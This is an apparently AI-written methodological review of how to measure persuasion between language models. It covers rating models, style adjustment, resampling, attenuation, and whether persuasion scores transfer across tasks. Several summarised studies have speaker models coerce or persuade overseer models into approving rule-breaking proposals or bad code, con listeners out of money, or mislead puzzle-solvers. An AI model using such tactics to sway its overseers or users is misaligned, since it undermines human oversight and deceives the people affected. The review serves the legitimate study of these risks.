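The model is mainly for measuring how much actors, partners and relationships vary, not for ranking individuals. Laustsen and colleagues found that listeners varied more than speakers, and the model suits that comparison because it can subtract the variation due to particular pairs and to chance. It also includes a correlation between an individual's actor and partner effects, which would show whether language models that persuade well are also easy to persuade.

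Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, gives four people as the minimum for a group in which everyone rates everyone else. Laustsen and colleagues' main grid, with four language models, just meets that minimum. Kenny also says the data should come from a scale, such as seven-point ratings, rather than yes-or-no answers. *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) adapts the social relations model to proportions, such as a listener choosing a label in seven of ten runs.

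The social relations model has no term for the question, but models from educational testing do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes one of these, the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. An extended version adds a term for how severely each rater marks, which resembles listener resistance.

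### Adjusting for style

Researchers can add a term for any measurable difference between two contestants, as *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) does in general form. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, uses this method to adjust for writing style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms for length and for the number of headings, bold passages and lists:

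log-odds that answer A wins = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

The length difference is the gap between the two lengths divided by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Among the style features, length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

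Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A chain of reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the length coefficient reflects quality as well as length. The truth effect is confounded in a similar way when speakers defend their own answers, because the questions a speaker gets right differ from those it gets wrong. Assigning each speaker an answer to defend solves this problem, and assigning response lengths could do the same for the length effect. Li and colleagues hope to run randomized trials of this kind.

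A style adjustment also changes what the speaker term means. If a speaker persuades listeners mainly by writing long messages, adjusting for length removes most of its advantage. That is right for a researcher comparing the quality of arguments, but the unadjusted figure is better for an operator who wants to know which model will sway the others.

### When no single ranking fits

A model that gives each debater a single strength rating can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their debates, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. Perhaps A's confidence beats B, B's careful checking exposes C's false quotations, and C's mass of detail beats A. Each debater wins half its debates, so all three get the same rating and the model predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong by 10 percentage points each time.

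The error is larger when some pairs never meet. Ratings fitted to only the first two results predict that A will beat C 69% of the time, but A actually wins 40%. A Swiss tournament leaves many pairs unplayed. Adding a term for each pair would describe the cycle correctly, but the model would no longer rank the players.

Small samples can also produce cycles by chance. If three debaters are equally good, each match is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible combinations of winners form a cycle, so 25% of such experiments would produce one. In *Game Arena* (2026), which compares language models in strategic games, random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full set of results contained none. Before reporting a cycle, researchers should check that each of its three win rates is clearly different from 50%. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic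 Transitivity* (2026) offers a formal test of the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

Ratings can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A has the edge over both opponents, but its average win rate is 51% and B's is 69.5%. If each pair debates equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks debaters by their total wins, so it puts B first. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) shows more generally that Elo may give the wrong order in such cases. Researchers should publish the full table of win rates beside the ratings so readers can see these patterns.

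Ratings can also be wrong about matches between related models. Using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the versions' ratings predicted. They suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. If debate judges do the same, the rating gap between two versions of one debater will understate how often the better version beats the other.

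### Resampling whole questions

A standard regression treats every result as independent, but each question appears in many pairings. Suppose four speakers each address the three other models on 100 questions, giving 1,200 results, or 12 per question. If results on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the overall adoption rate is only as precise as one from 375 independent results (1,200 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.2)). The true margin of error is then about 1.8 times what the standard formula gives.

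If two speakers address the same listeners on the same questions, however, treating their results as independent would make the interval for the difference between them too wide. An unusually easy question raises both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference.

Resampling whole questions, a form of cluster bootstrap, handles both cases. The researcher draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps every result for each question drawn, including all speakers, listeners, sides and repeated runs. A question drawn twice has its results counted twice. The researcher then fits the model again and records the terms. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the values for each term as its interval. Reworded versions of a question must also stay together. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering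 over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does this by resampling 29 basic tasks with all their variants.

Wang and colleagues compared six pairs of models on each of 200 sets of research papers, for 1,200 comparisons in total. Resampling the sets instead of the individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11–27%. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples because the gaps between them were large. If the gaps were smaller, switching to resampling by set might make the ranking less certain.

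Resampling can be unreliable when there are few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated tests with related groups of questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that modelled the groups contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. Resampling questions also keeps the same speakers and listeners in every draw, so the intervals don't reflect how much the estimates would change with other models.

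## Whether persuasion scores carry over to other tasks

Resampling questions shows how much a persuasion score might change with other questions of the same kind, but not how it would change on a different task. Readers often assume that scores carry over anyway. For example, a developer might rank models by how well they argue about politics, then use that ranking to judge which could persuade an automated reviewer to approve bad code.

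The claim that persuasiveness "transfers" can mean at least three things. It can mean that if one model is more persuasive than another on political opinions, it is also more persuasive on factual questions or in a negotiation. It can mean that a speaker who changes the opinion a listener states also changes what the listener does. Or it can mean that models that persuade well also resist persuasion well, or solve the underlying task well themselves. Evidence for one of these claims provides little evidence for the others, since a model could be the best persuader on every topic and still be easy to persuade.

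Earlier studies had already given reasons to expect unstable rankings. Huang and Zhang found that the rankings of models under two kinds of pushback were unrelated. In Laustsen and colleagues' study, messages backfired more often on some classification tasks than on others. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the gaps between debaters depended on whether the judge could read the source.

### How noise hides transfer

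Researchers usually test for transfer by correlating two sets of scores for the same models. Random error in either set pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Charles Spearman worked out its size in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability is the share of variation in models' scores that comes from real differences between the models. If the true correlation between scores on two tasks is 0.8 and the scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.52 (0.8 × √0.42). A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities would conclude that persuasiveness carries over only moderately.

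Reliability depends on how many items each model attempts:

reliability = B ÷ (B + W ÷ n)

B is the variance of the models' true scores, W is the variance of a single model's results from item to item, and n is the number of items. Suppose each item ends in success or failure, with success rates near 50%, so W is about 0.25. If the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, B is 0.01. Reliability is then 0.5 with 25 items, 0.8 with 100 and 0.9 with 225.

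Subtracting a control score makes a persuasion score less reliable, because the difference contains the errors of both measurements. If listeners' scores with and without a message each have a reliability of 0.8, are equally spread out and correlate at 0.6, the difference has a reliability of only 0.5 ((0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6)). Matched controls are still necessary, but tests that use them need more items.

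Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in Spearman's formula undoes the attenuation, so 0.52 becomes 0.8 again. But this corrects only for the errors that the reliability estimate covers. Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting a test's items in half and comparing the models' scores on the two halves. Both halves normally share a listener, a judge and a prompt, so the estimate doesn't reflect how much the scores would change with different ones. The correction also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few models.

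### The same speakers on several tasks

The broadest test of stable rankings so far, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, compares nine published methods on the same fifteen models. GPT-4.1-mini is the listener in every method that needs one and GPT-4o is the judge, so no speaker gets an easier audience than another. Eight of the nine methods gave reliable rankings:

| What the speaker has to do | Correlation with the average ranking on the other methods | Correlation with general capability |
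|---|---|---|
| Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Argue for a claim about politics or society | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Make the listener say a secret codeword without noticing | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.40 | 0.50 |
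| Con the listener out of money | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Write misleading evidence for a false claim | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The average correlation between pairs of these methods was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.25 means that the model that scores higher on one method will also score higher on another about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across all nine methods, seven different models came first.

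Noise explains little of the disagreement. The eight methods had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, and correcting for unreliability only raised the average correlation to 0.29. The number of models is a bigger source of uncertainty, since the interval for the average runs from 0.00 to 0.50.

Rankings were much more stable within a method than between methods. In the false-claim test, the ranking for each of eleven persuasion strategies correlated with the combined ranking at 0.64 to 0.95. Bozdag and colleagues likewise reported stable rankings of speakers across opinions and false claims. Replacing the listener with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 in the two methods where the researchers tried it. These results suggest that rankings depend more on what the speaker has to do than on the topic, the tactic or the listener. The meat test is an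 exception, because its rankings of speakers with an easily persuaded simulated person and with a hard-to-persuade one correlated at −0.30.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in models' willingness to do the task rather than their skill. The main analysis counts a refusal as an attempt that had no effect. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods but last on the codeword game, because it refused to play every time. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

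Models can also decline a task without saying so. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright to write misleading evidence, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 91%, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Counting this way also raised the method's average correlation with the other reliable methods from −0.26 to 0.38. It may overstate the success of models that decline often, because they may be declining the claims that are hardest to defend.

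The agreement between persuasion rankings on different tasks partly reflects general capability, which the researchers measured with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. Removing the part of each ranking that capability predicts lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between the tests on political claims and on eating less meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01. This link to capability isn't a flaw in the scores, since being more capable may well make a model more persuasive. But if one persuasion score predicts another only through capability, an ordinary capability test would predict it too.

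The average correlation between methods was 0.35 for the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, which were mostly the weaker ones. It was 0.00 for the five that they accessed through developers' servers, which included the strongest. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but regulators care most about how persuasive these models are.

A still lower figure, 0.055, comes from Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*. They ranked six models in a bargaining game, a debate, a shared-resource game, a sales conversation and a hiring-style committee, and four of the ten correlations between tasks were negative. Only the debate score measures how far a speaker persuaded anyone. The others measure how often or how much a model misbehaved, for example by overstating its valuation by more than 10% in the bargaining game or giving a buyer misleading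 answers. A model could mislead often and convince nobody, so those four rankings reflect willingness to manipulate more than persuasiveness. With only six models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.45, so even the lowest value, −0.60, could easily be due to chance.

*Inter-Agent Influence* tests the same speaker models in five settings and finds no clear ranking of them, because their performance varied so much between settings. In three settings, the speaker asks an overseer model to approve a proposal that breaks the rules. Among these, persuasion had the largest effect in code review and the smallest in a review of research methods. The other two settings are a negotiation over a meeting time and a joint research project.

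The effect of willingness is easier to see for coercion, in which the speaker threatens the overseer. Telling models to coerce raised approvals by 5.7 points on average, but the estimated increase was 15.0 points in runs where a model actually tried. For persuasion, the two figures were close, at 18.9 and 17.7 points. All four figures also include the effect of giving the overseer extra chances to approve, because the runs without influence stopped at the overseer's first decision.

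### From a changed opinion to a changed action

Most persuasion scores measure a listener's stated opinion. Bozdag and colleagues found that listeners sometimes reported agreeing with a false claim and then chose a different answer to the question that the claim addressed, so stated opinion alone doesn't reliably predict behaviour. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) studied whether persuading a model on one topic changes how it later carries out an unrelated task.

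The listener in the main experiments was gpt-4.1-nano, a small model, acting as an agent that can write code or search the web. It first stated its view on a controversial issue, such as whether the risks of deliberately altering the climate outweigh the benefits. It then read an argument for the opposite side, restated that position in its own words and gave its view again. After that, it solved a programming problem or researched an unrelated topic. One control used a neutral earlier conversation with the same number of turns, and the other had no added content.

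| Average per run | No added content | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent coding | 21.4 s | 51.0 s | 25.2 s |
| Size of each code revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Time spent on web research | 83.1 s | 61.5 s | 95.9 s |
| Website domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Jeong and colleagues emphasize that web research took 56% longer after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. But it took only 15% longer than in the runs without added content, and the agent visited about as many domains as in those runs. In all four rows, the results after the neutral conversation differ more from the no-content runs than the results after the persuasive one do. The difference between the two conversations may therefore be due more to the neutral conversation's effect on the agent than to persuasion. Jeong and colleagues also found similar changes in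 behaviour whether or not the argument had changed the agent's view.

They then tested whether conditions in which the agent was easier to persuade also produced larger changes in behaviour. They found no reliable link across combinations of assigned personality and persuasion tactic (p-values from 0.083 to 0.854). Noise could have hidden a link, because the standard deviation of the behavioural measures was often larger than the mean, which made the estimated changes in behaviour imprecise. For example, if the reliability were 0.1 for those changes and 0.6 for susceptibility, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.2.

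The susceptibility score was a doubtful measure of persuasion. With no persuasion tactic, gpt-4.1-nano changed its view and kept the new one in 51.5% of trials. With the five tactics, it did so in 63.3% to 69.4%, so it reached most of its score without an argument. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate without a tactic was 86.7%, higher than with any of the five.

Even a precise null result here would leave the main question open, because the tasks were unrelated to the claims. Testing whether an agent that changes its mind about climate engineering then researches smoking differently does not show whether an agent persuaded that a medicine is unsafe stops recommending it. In a further test, Jeong and colleagues wrote a stance into the prompt immediately before the web task. Agents made 3.2 searches on average when the prompt stated belief in the claim, 4.4 when it stated disbelief and 4.3 when it was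 neutral. So a stated stance can affect later behaviour, although a sentence in the prompt could do this without persuading the agent.

Scoring an action directly avoids having to infer it from an opinion. *Inter-Agent Influence* does this by scoring the overseer's approval. In the joint research project, telling the speaker to persuade made its partner 21 points more likely to change research direction. These scores don't show whether a test of opinions would have predicted them, because that requires measuring both outcomes for the same speakers. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* comes closest. Some of its eight methods score changes in belief, others the quality of an argument, and others behaviour such as handing over money. Pairs of methods that scored the same kind of outcome had an average correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for pairs that scored different kinds.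 With so few methods, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that opinion scores form one consistent group and action scores another.

### Persuading, resisting and solving

A game with two roles can measure whether good persuaders are also good at resisting persuasion. In *AREG* (Adversarial Resource Extraction Game; Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), the listener had an imaginary $100 lottery prize and was told to lose as little of it as possible. The speaker played a friendly fundraiser or salesperson and had up to ten turns to get the money. A third model, Grok 4.1 Fast, read each reply and recorded a payment only if the listener handed over money immediately and without conditions. Each of eight models played every other model five times in each role, for a total of 280 games.

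Each model has separate ratings for attack and defence, both starting at 1,500. After every game, the speaker's attack rating changes as follows:

new rating = old rating + 24 × (share of the money taken − expected share)

The expected share comes from the gap between the speaker's attack rating and the listener's defence rating, through the usual Elo formula. The listener's defence rating changes in the same way according to the share it keeps. The table adds the average share that each model took as a speaker, calculated from the published results for each pair, and the average share it lost as a listener:

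| Model | Attack rating | Share taken | Defence rating | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1428 | 28% | 1609 | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1415 | 22% | 1644 | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1405 | 25% | 1620 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | 19% | 1600 | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1392 | 22% | 1694 | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1390 | 19% | 1646 | 13% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1357 | 11% | 1502 | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 1354 | 11% | 1550 | 34% |

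The rank correlation between attack and defence ratings was 0.33 (p = 0.42) across eight models. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that persuading and resisting are distinct capabilities. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, which includes both no correlation and a strong one.

The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the results and in the method. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Grok are within three points of one another on attack, and taking $13 more in the final game would have raised a model's rating by three points. In an appendix, Sakhawat and Sadab report a correlation of 0.63 when they use the ratings instead of their rank order. Ranking the models by the shares of money taken and lost gives about 0.55. All three correlations come from the same 280 games.

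Every model had a higher defence rating than attack rating, by 216 points on average. With equal ratings, speakers would be expected to get half the money, but they got only about a fifth, so the gap follows from how much the listeners kept. It doesn't show that resisting persuasion is easier than persuading in general. The correlation compares two roles in one fundraising game, so it can't show whether scores carry over to another task.

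*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) also examines the ability to solve the task. The listener plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto goal squares and can get them permanently stuck. The speaker advises the listener, either to help it or to make it fail. A planning program gives the speaker the solution, so it can tell good advice from bad even if it can't solve the puzzle itself. The persuasion measure excludes cases where the listener would have reached the speaker's intended outcome without advice.

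| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Success at making others fail | Resistance to harmful advice (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 54.5% | −0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 61.4% | −0.42 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 59.1% | −0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 43.2% | −0.36 |

The resistance score counts a puzzle as 1 if the model solves it despite harmful advice and as −1 if the model fails because of that advice. Grok 4 Fast solved nearly all the puzzles alone but only about a quarter when a speaker misled it. This one case is enough to show that skill at a task doesn't guarantee resistance.

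It is harder to show that the abilities are unrelated. Robinson and colleagues found no significant link between solving puzzles and either persuasion or resistance, and describe the three as separate capacities. But based on the table, the rank correlation between solving puzzles alone and making others fail is 0.7, which would be strong if it held for more than five models. Claude Sonnet 4's low score as a speaker may also have another cause, since it sometimes gave helpful hints when told to mislead.

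Telling listeners that the advice might be malicious changed some models' scores much more than others'. On a measure that combines resisting bad advice with accepting good advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.03 to 0.63, while DeepSeek R1 rose from 0.16 to 0.18. Even on the same puzzles, a model's resistance score without the warning poorly predicted its resistance with the warning.

On average, listeners solved 88% of the puzzles with helpful advice and 37% with harmful advice. All ten puzzles come from the same game, so the results can't show whether a model's skill at persuading or resisting carries over to other tasks.

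### How to test for transfer

A proper test needs many more models than most of these studies used. If the measured correlation between two tasks is 0.5, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 with 8 models, from 0.0 to 0.8 with 15, and from 0.2 to 0.7 with 30. Thirty versions of a few models would be less informative than thirty unrelated ones, because versions of the same model tend to behave alike.

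Every speaker should attempt every task and argue both sides of the same claims to the same listeners, with a matched control for each listener. The tasks should include at least two of each kind, such as two on opinions, two on false claims and two in which the listener has to act. Otherwise, a low correlation between an opinion test and a negotiation could mean either that the kinds of task differ or that scores on any two tasks, even of the same kind, would correlate just as weakly.

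Using the same listener for every task can make transfer look stronger than it is, because a speaker whose style suits that listener will do well on all of them. With several listeners, researchers can score speakers on one task with half of the listeners and on another task with the other half, then correlate the two sets of scores.

A statistical model can then separate the part of a speaker's score that carries over from the part that belongs to one task:

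score = overall average + speaker effect + task effect + speaker-by-task effect + chance

share that carries over = speaker variance ÷ (speaker variance + speaker-by-task variance)

If the speaker variance is 25 and the speaker-by-task variance is 75, the speaker variance is 25% of their sum, and two tasks will correlate at 0.25 on average once noise is removed. A general persuasion score would therefore need to average over several tasks. The mean of three tasks would correlate at about 0.5 with the mean of three others from the same pool, and the mean of nine would correlate at about 0.75 with the mean of nine others. These estimates would be too optimistic if persuasion and manipulation tasks form separate groups, as the comparison of nine methods tentatively suggests.

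Each task needs enough items for a reliability of about 0.9, and repeating part of the test on another day with reworded prompts would show whether the split-half figure is too high. Researchers should record open and disguised refusals for each speaker and task, then calculate the correlations twice, once counting refusals as failures and once using only the claims that every speaker argued. Measuring the same models' general capability would show how much of any transfer a capability test could have predicted.

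Testing whether a change in opinion carries over to action requires a task in which the action depends on the claim. Suppose a speaker argues that a software library is insecure. The researcher can then copy the conversation, ask one copy of the listener to rate the claim, and ask the other to write a program for which the library is the obvious choice, so that neither answer affects the other. Repeating this with many speakers and libraries would show whether the speakers that change ratings most also change the choice of library most. Giving a third copy an unrelated programming task would show whether the message had simply disrupted the listener's work in general.

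Testing whether more persuasive models are also better at resisting persuasion requires each model to act as both speaker and listener on several tasks. The resistance score should distinguish rejecting wrong messages from accepting right ones. Researchers could then compare a model's persuasion score on one task with its resistance score on another, so that a quirk of a single game, such as a generous lottery winner, doesn't affect both.
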